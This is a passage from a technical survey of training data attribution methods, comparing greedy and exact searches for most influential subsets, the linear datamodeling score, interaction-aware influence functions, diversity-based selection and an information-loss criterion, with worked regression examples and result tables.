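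In regression, recomputing each point's effect after every removal may well be worth the extra computation. Huang and colleagues compared how well additive, greedy and specialised optimisation methods could detect whether dropping less than 1% of a dataset would reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Many of the methods missed real reversals, even with one input variable and an intercept. A point with very high leverage and a small residual could cause this, as could a small clump of points far from the rest. Only adaptive greedy removal with exact individual effects passed every test, and it could be orders of magnitude faster than the specialised methods.

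But greedy removal never puts a point back, so it can't reach the best group if its first choice isn't in that group. In Theorem 3.5, it fails this way on two clusters of copies because it starts with a member of the wrong cluster.

The greedy group is also not guaranteed, in general, to come close to the best one. Greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible score when the score is submodular (has diminishing returns) and never falls as the group grows. This guarantee doesn't cover duplicates, because removing each further copy has a larger effect than removing the one before. Hu and colleagues also examine the approximation that keeps the first two terms of the series, which is submodular only if no pair of examples has a positive interaction. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that no pair does is at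 most about one in a thousand for 20 examples, and it shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows.

### Removed score over remaining curvature

An exact search is possible in a narrower setting. Konrad and Kuschnig study regressions with one coefficient of interest, such as the effect of a treatment on an outcome. If there are other covariates, they first subtract from the input and the outcome whatever the covariates predict, and then regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the input. With $x_i$ as the adjusted input and $r_i$ as prediction minus label, removing a group from this last regression changes the coefficient by exactly

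$$\hat\beta^{\setminus S} - \hat\beta = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{j\notin S} x_j^2}$$

The numerator is the removed score, which is the group's contribution to the sum of scores that equaled zero at the old fit. The denominator is the remaining curvature, which measures how strongly the other points constrain the coefficient. An influence function uses the same numerator but divides by the curvature of the full dataset.

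The earlier line through the origin, fitted to (1, 5), (1, 14) twice and (3, 29), has a slope of 10. The point (1, 5) has a score of 5 and a curvature of 1, (3, 29) has a score of 3 and a curvature of 9, and the total curvature is 12. Removing (1, 5) raises the slope by 5/11, about 0.45, and removing (3, 29) raises it by 3/3, or 1. Removing both raises it by 8/2, or 4, almost three times the sum of the individual effects. Konrad and Kuschnig call this joint influence. Even a point that the line fits perfectly, with a score of zero, can contribute to it, because removing the point shrinks the denominator under the other points' scores. Two points with positive individual effects can't cancel each other in this setting, because their scores add up and the curvature only shrinks.

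Greedy removal also fails in their five-point illustration because of joint influence. The goal is to find the three points whose removal changes the slope most. Greedy removal takes point A first because it has the largest individual effect. But the best group is the three leftmost points, which don't include A and whose removal makes the slope exactly zero. Since A has a larger individual effect than any of them, at least one of the three falls outside the top three by individual effect. Removing them together takes away enough score and curvature to change the slope more than removing any group of three that includes A.

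Their exact algorithm avoids this trap by choosing the whole group afresh in every round. Write $s_i = x_i r_i$ for a point's score, $q_i = x_i^2$ for its curvature and $T$ for the total curvature. A group changes the coefficient by more than some number $\eta$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in S}(s_i + \eta\, q_i) > \eta\, T$$

The left side is a sum, so the group of size $k$ that maximises it is the $k$ points with the largest values of $s_i + \eta q_i$. The algorithm starts at $\eta = 0$, takes these $k$ points, calculates the actual change in the coefficient when they are removed, and uses that change as the next $\eta$. It stops when the group no longer changes. This applies Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios.

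In the four-point example with $k = 1$, the first round compares scores of 5 and 3 and picks (1, 5), as an influence function would. Removing that point has an actual effect of 0.45. With $\eta = 0.45$, the values become about 5.5 for (1, 5) and 7.1 for (3, 29), so the second round switches to (3, 29), whose effect is 1. The third round picks (3, 29) again, so the search stops.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always finishes and returns a best group of size $k$, provided that no group of that size removes all the curvature. It finishes because there are only finitely many groups and, after at most one round, the effect of the group it has found rises strictly each round until the algorithm stops. The number of rounds could in theory still be very large, but in their runtime tests the median was three and the maximum was six. Finding the best 100,000 points out of a million took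 less than 200 milliseconds. On datasets of up to 50 points and groups of up to three, they checked the answers by trying every group. The algorithm found the true optimum in all of the more than 10,000 simulations per design, while greedy selection sometimes missed it.

They then applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit. Removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, and removing 15 is enough to do so in all seven. Greedy removal usually came close to the largest possible change, but often with a different group of observations. In one direction for the Mongolia trial, the change it produced fell well short of the largest possible and never caught up. This helps explain why greedy removal worked so well for Huang and colleagues, who asked whether a conclusion could be reversed. That depends on the size of the change, whereas attribution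 is about which examples are responsible.

Every dataset has some most influential set, so an extreme group isn't necessarily suspicious. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025), a companion paper, fits an extreme-value distribution to the maximum influence expected by chance and tests the observed influence against it.

The exact algorithm requires the ratio form, which predictions that use several coefficients, or a neural network's millions of parameters, generally lack. In the five-point example with the intercept, removing points changes both the slope and the intercept, and the two changes interact. The guarantee also assumes that the adjustment for covariates stays fixed, so it doesn't cover analyses that redo it after each removal.

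Removing a group can also fail to explain individual predictions. Konrad and Kuschnig predict the similarity of two sentences from one number, the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations from a language model), using 5,749 training pairs. Removing 5,000 pairs, chosen to raise the slope most, would increase one query's predicted score from 0.81 to 1.43 and another's from 0.58 to 1.02. Both predictions rise by the same factor because each is the slope times the query's input. The most influential training pairs are therefore the same for every query with a positive input, so they don't show what is special about any one prediction.

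### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often judge attribution methods by how well sums of individual scores predict the results of retraining. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. To calculate it for a query $q$, one draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each, and trains several models on each subset. Let $F_q(S_m)$ be the average output on the query of the models trained on $S_m$, and let $\tau_i(q)$ be the method's score for example $i$. Then

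$$\mathrm{LDS}_q = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big(\big(F_q(S_m)\big)_{m=1}^{M},\; \Big(\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(q)\Big)_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

The Spearman correlation is 1 if the sums put the subsets in the same order as the retrained models do, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The final figure is this correlation averaged over queries.

This takes a lot of training, and the result depends on how much of it one does. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 40 on each of 300 random halves. If $\lambda$ is the variance from chance in training divided by the variance from the choice of subset, then averaging over $R$ models per subset multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by

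$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

and the Spearman correlation shrinks similarly. Their median estimate of $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 was 3.43. At that level, a method would get about 77% of its noise-free correlation with five models per subset, and only 48% with one. Two papers can therefore report quite different figures for equally good methods. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

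Since the score tests sums, Hu and colleagues ask whether a high value means that a method attributes well or only that it fits an additive assumption that may be false. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Four of the six possible pairs of groups succeed. By symmetry, every group has the same Shapley value, which is a group's contribution averaged over all orders of adding the groups. All six pairs therefore have the same sum, which can't be used to predict which pairs succeed, even though the Shapley values are correct. Other additive scores wouldn't help much, because the successful pairs and the failing pairs always have the same average sum.

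The loss also appeared in one of their retraining experiments, which used eight groups of data and one training seed. The direct predictions of one datamodel with interactions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outcomes. Replacing these predictions with sums of the same datamodel's Shapley values lowered the correlation to 0.386. They conclude that the linear datamodeling score is insufficient as the only measure of such models. This is fairly simple to fix, because Vary and colleagues define the score for any prediction about a subset. A method that scores whole sets can therefore be evaluated using its own predictions instead of sums.

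Additive predictions can be very accurate for random removals. *MAGIC* (2025), which differentiates through the training process to estimate the effect of each example's weight, reached scores near 1 when predicting the effect of dropping a random 1% of the data, but its scores fell when the share rose to 20%. Linear regression suggests why summed influences can rank even random halves well. When there are many more examples than coefficients, removing any random half of the data leaves about half the curvature. The summed influences are then too small by a factor of about two for every subset, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

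A cluster of similar examples is a very different subset from a random half of the training data. If the data contains ten copies of a photograph, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws. A test with 300 random halves will usually include no such case, so a method can score high on it and still badly underestimate the effect of removing all ten copies.

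## Influence functions with interaction or diversity terms

An influence function omits the terms $B_{ij}$, which describe how one example's effect depends on whether another is still in the training data. Some methods restore part of these terms. Others add a diversity bonus to the sum of individual scores.

### Where interactions come from

Let $f$ be the target, meaning the quantity whose change we want to estimate, such as the loss on a query or the average loss on held-out examples. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ be the estimated shift of the parameters on removing example $i$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over a group. Differentiating $f$ with respect to the weights of two examples gives

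$$B_{ij} = \underbrace{u_i^\top H_f\, u_j}_{\text{target term}} + \underbrace{\nabla f^\top \frac{\partial^2\hat\theta}{\partial\varepsilon_i\,\partial\varepsilon_j}}_{\text{shift term}}$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The target term exists because the target is curved: even if two parameter shifts simply add up, their effects on the loss needn't. The shift term exists because the parameter shifts themselves don't add up.

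Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, restored the shift term. They ignored third derivatives of the training loss. Apart from factors that depend on the fraction of data removed, their estimate of the group's parameter shift is

$$u_S + H^{-1}H_S\,u_S$$

where $H_S$ is the group's own contribution to the curvature. In linear regression this adds the next term of the series for the exact effect, so it captures the beginning of what Hu and colleagues call amplification. For $c$ copies of a point with leverage $h$, the exact effect is $1/(1-ch)$ times the summed influence, and the corrected estimate is $1+ch$ times it. If $ch$ is 0.2, these factors are 1.25 and 1.2, but if $ch$ is 0.9 they are 10 and 1.9.

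Basu and colleagues tested the correction mainly on logistic regression. For random groups of handwritten digits that exceeded 36% of the data, it almost always raised the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results by more than 40%. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% even when the groups were small. On a network with two hidden layers, the estimates were too small with or without the correction, and neither version correlated significantly with the retraining results.

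*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* restores the target term instead. It keeps the summed parameter shift and expands the target to second order. The estimated change in $f$ from removing a group is then

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}^-(S) = \nabla f^\top u_S + \tfrac12\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

and the estimated change from adding a group is

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}^+(S) = -\nabla f^\top u_S + \tfrac12\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

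The paper averages the training loss instead of summing it, so its formulas also contain factors of $1/N$. The quadratic part is half the sum of $\kappa(i,j) = u_i^\top H_f u_j$ over all pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. If $H_f$ has only positive eigenvalues, $\kappa$ is an inner product that measures how similarly two examples act on the target.

### Why similar examples lose value when added

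Adding a group shifts the parameters by $-u_S$ instead of $u_S$. This flips the sign of the linear term but not the quadratic term, which contains the shift twice. When we remove similar helpful examples, both terms raise the loss, so it rises by more than the summed influence. When we add them, the linear term lowers the loss but the quadratic term raises it, which penalizes similarity.

A query with a squared loss shows how this penalty works. Suppose the model's prediction is 1 too high, so the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. Adding a certain example would lower the prediction by 0.6 and the loss to 0.08. If we also add an exact copy and assume that the shifts add up, the prediction ends up 0.2 too low and the loss is 0.02. The example therefore lowers the loss by 0.42 and its copy by only 0.06, whereas the influence function predicts a reduction of 0.6 for each. A second copy would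 push the prediction further below the label and raise the loss to 0.32.

In this calculation, the second copy adds almost nothing because the first has already corrected most of the error. The second copy would also move the prediction less than the first in real training, but the interaction-aware estimate leaves out this effect. The omission also affects estimates for removal. For two identical helpful copies, the estimate for removing both is at most four times the estimate for removing one, while the actual ratio in the earlier deer example was 61.

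The two corrections can change the estimate in opposite directions, and a complete second-order estimate would need both. If several copies share a wrong label, the shift term increases the estimated benefit of removing them, as it should in linear regression, while the target term reduces it.

### Same label, different label

For logistic regression with two classes, the interaction has a simple form. With $p_i$ as the predicted probability that example $i$ has label 1, and $y_i$ as its actual label, 0 or 1,

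$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\; x_a^\top M x_b, \qquad M = H^{-1}H_f H^{-1}$$

The factor $p_i - y_i$ is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0. If two inputs are similar ($x_a^\top M x_b > 0$), the sign of their interaction therefore depends only on whether their labels agree. If the labels agree, the interaction is positive and the examples are redundant, meaning that adding both lowers the loss by less than their separate effects suggest. If the labels differ, the interaction is negative and the examples are complementary. For example, a second picture of a deer in the same pose adds little to training, but a picture of a horse in that pose helps determine the boundary between the classes.

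The formula carries over to neural networks if the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters replaces the input $x$. With more than two classes, the rule about labels holds only if predictions also lean towards the correct class. Average interactions for handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 pictures fit this pattern. They were highest within a class and lowest between different classes that look alike.

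A negative interaction makes a pair "complementary" only in the sense that the pair does better than the sum of its members' separate effects, which can be true of a useless pair. Suppose we add the same photograph twice, once labeled "deer" and once "horse", and the model gives each label a probability of one half. The two parameter shifts cancel exactly, so the pair has no effect. Its interaction is still negative, because each copy alone would have disturbed the model.

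### Tests against retraining

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tests influence estimates by training new models without groups of similar examples, which are hard for additive methods. Each group contains a randomly chosen training example and those with the most similar model outputs. Each setting has 50 groups of 400 examples, or 100 examples for the small concrete dataset. The tests measure the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in average held-out loss.

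The six settings are logistic regression on handwritten digits; small networks on handwritten digits, clothing images, concrete strength data and Parkinson's disease data; and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. First-order influence did well in some settings but had correlations near zero in the harder ones. Adding the target term gave the highest correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67. Summed scores from TRAK, and from TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over training, did about as well as first-order influence.

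Adding Basu and colleagues' shift term to first-order influence gave unstable results. Using both terms should complete the second-order expansion, but it either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. The paper's explanation is that a network's retrained parameters needn't change smoothly as the weights of its training examples change, so a second derivative along that path is unreliable. The held-out loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so it doesn't have this problem.

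The choice of target probably accounts for part of the gain. Training brings the gradient of the training loss close to zero, and the gradient of the average held-out loss should be fairly small too unless the model overfits badly. The linear term is then small for any group, so the quadratic term accounts for more of the change in loss. The loss on a single query can have a much larger gradient, so the gain may be smaller when explaining one prediction.

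### Choosing training data with the interaction term

The addition formula also gives a rule for choosing data. Starting with an empty set, greedy selection repeatedly adds the candidate with the lowest value of

$$-\nabla f^\top u_i + u_S^\top H_f\,u_i + \tfrac12\,u_i^\top H_f\,u_i$$

The middle term is the candidate's total interaction with the examples already chosen. Keeping a running total of $H_f u_S$ lets the method update this term with little computation and without retraining between choices. The final set is not guaranteed to be close to the best one.

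In a small test, a network trained on 5,000 images was used to choose subsets of 500 or more, and a new network was then trained on each subset alone. On both handwritten digits and clothing, the interaction-aware subsets gave a lower held-out loss than random subsets and subsets chosen by the other influence methods. First-order influence did worse than random choice. Adding the shift term improved its results, but they were still worse than random choice at most subset sizes.

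The labels in the chosen subsets help explain this. A subset's class entropy measures how balanced its labels are and is unrelated to uncertainty about a query. If a fraction $p_c$ of the subset belongs to class $c$, its class entropy is $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, which is 2.30 for ten equally common classes and zero for a single class. Small subsets chosen by first-order influence, with or without the shift term, came mostly from a few classes. The interaction-aware subsets had about the same class entropy as random ones.

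The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and a pool of about 270,000 instruction-response pairs. For each of seven tasks, each method selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, to train the model on. LESS is an influence method that compares gradient directions. RDS+ and NV-Embed select examples whose text representations resemble those of the task. The table gives scores, averaged over five random seeds, for the four tasks where the methods differed most, and the average across all seven.

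| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 62.11 | 76.73 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 52.19 | 57.60 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 53.94 | 76.52 | 61.82 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

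The interaction-aware method beat random selection on every task and had the best score on five. The comparison with additive influence is the most informative, because the two methods used the same gradients and differed only in the interaction term. Both took about 31 GPU-hours, of which the greedy step took about 50 seconds per task. Half of the gap between their averages comes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Both similarity methods did better still on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems are so uniform that finding near-identical examples works well.

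The average also makes LESS and NV-Embed look worse than they generally were, because both scored below 9% on AQuA, another set of mathematics problems. Without AQuA, their averages would be 69.9 and 70.7, slightly above the 69.4 for random selection, and the interaction-aware method would still lead with 72.8.

These selection results are good evidence that the rule works, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the formula balances influence and similarity correctly in these experiments. The formula estimates the effect of adding a group to data the model has already learned from, whereas both experiments train on the chosen group without that data.

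### Adding a diversity term by hand

An older approach leaves the influence scores alone and adds a separate reward for variety. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose the set of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} I_i + \gamma\,R(S)$$

where $I_i$ is any importance score for an example, $R(S)$ measures diversity, and $\gamma$ sets how much diversity counts. In their main version, $R$ falls as the total similarity between pairs of inputs in the set rises. They suggest two ways to set $\gamma$: choose how much influence to give up, or try many values and keep the one that puts the chosen examples furthest apart on average. For four clothing images, giving up 10% of the influence bought 50% more diversity.

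Bhatt and colleagues also tested whether such sets help people. Twenty participants saw ten images from each method, and rated the model's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 with the diverse images and 2.6 with the most influential ones. These ratings show what people find convincing, not whether the explanation is correct. In a more demanding study, people drew a classifier's boundary after seeing ten labeled points. The cosine similarity between the drawn and actual boundaries averaged 0.99 with diverse points, 0.39 with the most influential ones and 0.33 with random ones. But the data had only two dimensions and the boundary was a straight line, so points spread across the plane had an obvious advantage.

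Measuring diversity by input similarity also ignores labels. A deer and a horse in the same pose count as redundant, although the logistic regression result treats them as complementary. Comparing gradients avoids this, because examples with similar inputs and opposite labels have gradients that point in roughly opposite directions. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, use such a comparison in their objective:

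$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{Rel}(i) - \lambda\sum_{i\neq j\in S} w(i,j)$$

$\mathrm{Rel}(i)$ is the total influence of example $i$ on a small set of target examples. The penalty $w(i,j)$ is one plus the cosine between the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$, summed over stages of training with weights that depend on the learning rate.

Adding one to the cosine keeps the penalty from going below zero, which makes the objective submodular. However, for sets of a fixed size, this adds the same constant to every set's total penalty, so it doesn't change which set is best. Submodularity is therefore little evidence that the objective describes the data well. Zhao and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for their greedy procedure, because adding a very redundant example can lower the objective.

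They chose 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000 and added some synthetic ones to fill gaps. The resulting models consistently outperformed those trained on data from LESS, and the advantage was larger with fewer examples. Most of the gain came from the selection objective, and less came from the synthetic examples. Users still have to choose the weight $\lambda$, as they do $\gamma$ in *DIVINE*. In the certainty scores of Tailor and colleagues, diversity comes from the score itself.

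### A few examples to show a person

A diversity term only spreads the selection across high-influence examples, which are often outliers. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method would select a diverse set of outliers if outliers were the influential points. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, argue that this makes the approach unsuitable for explanations and propose choosing examples that are both representative and influential.

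Their method takes the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks from them one at a time. Each choice balances the example's influence against how much it improves coverage, defined as

$$F(S) = \sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$$

where $V$ is the set of candidates. Each candidate counts through its similarity to the closest chosen example. A second copy of a chosen example therefore adds nothing, and an outlier adds little because few candidates are close to it. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the balance, with 0 giving the plain ranking and 1 giving coverage alone.

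To compare sets without retraining, Schoenegger and Roth try to reconstruct the gradient $g$ of the query's loss from the gradients of the chosen examples. The chosen gradients form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the weights $t$ must be non-negative and add up to one. The score, in decibels, is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g-At\|^2}$$

Guessing a gradient of zero gives a score of 0. A score of 20 means that the squared error is a hundredth of the squared gradient, and −20 means that it is a hundred times the squared gradient.

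They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and chose training examples for 1,000 queries from a pool of about 86,600. Two rankings came from the gradient-based methods LESS and DataInf (which approximates influence functions). The third came from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query. The table shows the average scores for sets of ten.

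| How the ten were chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Influence and coverage, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| *DIVINE* | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

With the gradient-based rankings, the ten highest-ranked examples were far worse than ten chosen at random, and coverage improved the sets by only two or three decibels. Coverage helped much more with BM25, where the ranking was already good. Diversity and coverage can improve a good list of candidates, but they can't make up for a bad one. *DIVINE* did better than the balanced coverage method on both gradient-based rankings, so the scores also give little support to the specific objection against it.

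The score should be read with care because it depends heavily on the lengths of the gradients. At −22.87 decibels, the squared error is about 190 times the squared length of the query's gradient. A weighted average can miss by that much only if some of the chosen gradients are more than ten times as long as the query's. This fits the suspicion that the highest-ranked examples are outliers with large losses. The dependence on length also explains why the lowest-ranked examples appear to do best. Their weighted average is close to zero, so they score about as well as a guess of zero. Schoenegger and Roth consider this ranking desirable because removing such examples is unlikely to change the prediction, but that seems a weak reason to show them to anyone.

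Their validation experiment only partly supports the score. They trained each model for one step on the chosen examples and checked whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this change and the score was only 0.09 across all sets. It was 0.58 among sets that scored above zero, but that figure pools sets with very different correlations. The correlations were around 0.5 in all three models for sets from BM25, but ranged from −0.06 to −0.42 for sets from DataInf and LESS.

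BM25 doesn't use the model, so a high score doesn't show that the examples it selects affected the prediction. Schoenegger and Roth say they can't rule out that these examples had little or no influence during training. In Matlin and colleagues' terms, such a set may be good corroborative attribution without being contributive attribution.

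## Scoring a subset by the certainty lost when it is removed

Information loss is the rise in uncertainty about a query's output when a subset is missing from the training data. Tailor and colleagues define it for a whole subset from the start, so it needs no interaction terms and no separate reward for diversity. For a subset S of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ it is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D}\setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D}]$$

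where $f_*$ is the model's output on the query and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. This has the same form as the leave-subset-out effect, with entropy in place of the loss. To supply the variance that a trained network lacks, Tailor and colleagues put a simple statistical model on top of the network and take the entropy from that.

### The variance at the query

Suppose each input $x$ has a feature vector $\phi_x$, which in practice comes from the trained network's gradients. A Bayesian linear regression on these features has output $f(x) = \phi_x^\top w$, where the weights in $w$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training label is the output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This model is also a Gaussian process, in which the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ have prior covariance $k(x,x') = \phi_x^\top\phi_{x'}$.

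After training on all the data, the uncertainty about the weights depends on the matrix

$$\Lambda = I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi_j\phi_j^\top$$

and the variance of the output at the query is $v_* = \phi_*^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_*$. Each example adds a term to $\Lambda$ that makes the model more certain in the direction of that example's features. Removing S subtracts its terms, which raises the variance to some larger value $v_*^{\setminus S}$. Since the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, the score becomes

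$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{v_*^{\setminus S}}{v_*}$$

This formula doesn't use the labels. Tailor and colleagues also apply it to classifiers by treating the class labels as regression targets.

The score in nats depends on $\sigma^2$, which is chosen from a grid between $10^{-6}$ and $10^6$ by performance on held-out queries. A score of 0.3 nats is therefore meaningful only for a given $\sigma^2$, and it's safer to use the scores to rank subsets than to measure how much the network knows.

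### Removing several examples at once

Calculating $v_*^{\setminus S}$ doesn't require refitting the regression. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances $k$ between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ the list of covariances between the training inputs and the query. Tailor and colleagues derive

$$v_*^{\setminus S} = v_* + \alpha_S^\top Q_S\,\alpha_S, \qquad \alpha = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*, \qquad Q_S = \Big(\big[(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big]_{SS}\Big)^{-1}$$

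The subscripts select the entries that belong to $S$. The regression's prediction at the query is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$, so $\alpha_S$ lists the weights on the removed labels. $Q_S$ is the covariance matrix, including noise, that a model trained on the remaining data would predict for those labels. A group therefore has a large information loss if the prediction depends heavily on its labels and the rest of the data can't predict them.

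If a model is trained without S and then receives the labels in S, its prediction at the query shifts. The product $\alpha_S^\top Q_S\,\alpha_S$ is also the expected square of this shift under the model before those labels are known. Information loss thus measures how large an effect S should typically have on the prediction, whereas the leave-subset-out effect uses the actual labels in S.

The interactions come from a matrix in the earlier exact formula for group removal in linear regression. If $M_S$ contains the leverages and cross-leverages of the removed points, now with the prior included, then $Q_S = \sigma^2(I-M_S)^{-1}$. Information loss uses the full inverse, which an influence function replaces with the identity matrix.

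### Greedy removal without retraining

Finding the best subset still requires a search, which Tailor and colleagues approximate by removing one example at a time. For each remaining example $i$, let $c_i = \phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_*$ be the covariance between its output and the query's, and let $v_i = \phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i$ be the variance of its own output. The next example to remove is the one with the largest

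$$\frac{c_i^2}{\sigma^2 - v_i}$$

which is the amount by which its removal raises the query's variance. The denominator is always positive, because an example's own label keeps the variance of its output below the noise variance. After removing example $m$, the procedure subtracts its term from $\Lambda$. With $c_{im}$ as the covariance between the outputs at $i$ and $m$, this changes the remaining values to

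$$c_i + \frac{c_{im}\,c_m}{\sigma^2-v_m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_i + \frac{c_{im}^2}{\sigma^2-v_m}$$

If $i$ is nearly a copy of $m$, removing $m$ increases both $i$'s covariance with the query and $i$'s own variance, so $i$ moves up the ranking.

This follows the remove, refit, rescore procedure but updates a matrix instead of retraining. For CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues compress the feature vectors to 4,096 numbers, so $\Lambda$ has about 17 million entries and each update is fast. The drawback is that the features stay fixed, even though they come from a network trained on the examples being removed.

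The procedure works well on the earlier five-point regression, where we fitted a line with an intercept and predicted the value at x = 0.5. (This example and the next regression example use a prior so vague that it has no effect.) Greedy removal first removes (2, −2), for an information loss of 0.35 nats, and then (1, 0), for a total of 0.93 nats. These two points are also the pair whose removal changes the prediction most, although their labels did not affect the choice. Without them, the remaining inputs all lie to the left of the query, so the prediction is an extrapolation.

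The same example shows that information loss can't represent cancellation. Removing both end points changed the prediction less than removing (2, −2) alone, but their joint information loss is 0.36 nats, slightly more than the 0.35 for (2, −2). Removing data never reduces this model's uncertainty, so the score can't fall as the group grows.

Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that greedy removal has no performance guarantee here, because information loss isn't submodular.

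### A single example compared with influence functions and RelatIF

For one example, the information loss is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(i; x_*) = \tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{c_i^2}{v_*\,(\sigma^2-v_i)}\right)$$

Tailor and colleagues describe their method as aligned with classical influence scores in this case. We can test that by writing every score for the same regression, where $h_i = v_i/\sigma^2$ is the leverage of example $i$ and $r_i$ is its residual. The table omits factors shared by all training examples and gives the square root of the quantity behind information loss. Neither change affects the ranking.

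| Method | Score for example $i$ | Role of the residual | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the prediction | $c_i\,r_i$ | size and sign | yes |
| Exact removal | $c_i\,r_i/(1-h_i)$ | size and sign | yes |
| RelatIF | $c_i\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)/\sqrt{h_i}$ | sign only | yes |
| Information loss | $\lvert c_i\rvert/\sqrt{1-h_i}$ | none | no |

The covariance with the query is the only thing all four have in common. Information loss ranks examples in the same order as the size of their influence if all residuals are equal in size and all leverages are small. But real classifiers fit most training images well and a few badly, so their residuals are far from equal.

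Tailor and colleagues emphasise the resemblance to RelatIF, but their derivation cancels the residual completely, when in fact its sign remains.

They also point out that the two scores treat variance in opposite ways. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the outputs at example $i$ and at the query, the size of the RelatIF score is proportional to $|\rho_i|$, and

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(i; x_*) = \tfrac12\ln\left(1+\rho_i^2\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\right)$$

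If every example has the same leverage, the two rankings agree apart from the sign. Otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, RelatIF ranks a typical image with a correlation of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.01 above an unusual one with a correlation of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.2. Information loss ranks the unusual image first, because its loss is 0.030 nats, about seven times the typical image's 0.004 nats.

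Most of this difference comes from RelatIF's division by $\sqrt{h_i}$. In a model with 4,096 features, the leverages add up to at most 4,096, so the average over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is at most 0.08. At that leverage, the factor $1/\sqrt{1-h_i}$ raises the score in the table by only 4%. For most images, ranking by information loss is therefore close to ranking by plain covariance, which makes "influence without the residual" a better description of it than "unsigned RelatIF".

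### What the score loses by ignoring labels

Tailor and colleagues also claim that their criterion credits examples "for resolving predictive uncertainty rather than label noise". This is true in the sense that a surprising label can't raise a score that doesn't depend on labels. But for the same reason, the criterion can't withhold credit from an example with a noisy label. A deer photograph relabeled "frog" has the same features, so it makes the statistical model just as certain about the query, though now partly about the wrong answer.

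The earlier line through the origin, again with x = 1 as the query, shows both sides of this.

| Point removed | Influence estimate | Information loss (nats) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| (1, 14), either one | −0.33 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| (3, 29) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Information loss correctly ranks (3, 29) first, whereas the influence function ranked the outlier (1, 5) above it. But information loss gives (1, 5) and (1, 14) the same score, although removing them moves the prediction in opposite directions. If the label at x = 3 were 33, the point would lie exactly on the line through the origin that best fits the other three points, so removing it would leave the prediction unchanged. Information loss would nevertheless give it a score of 0.69.

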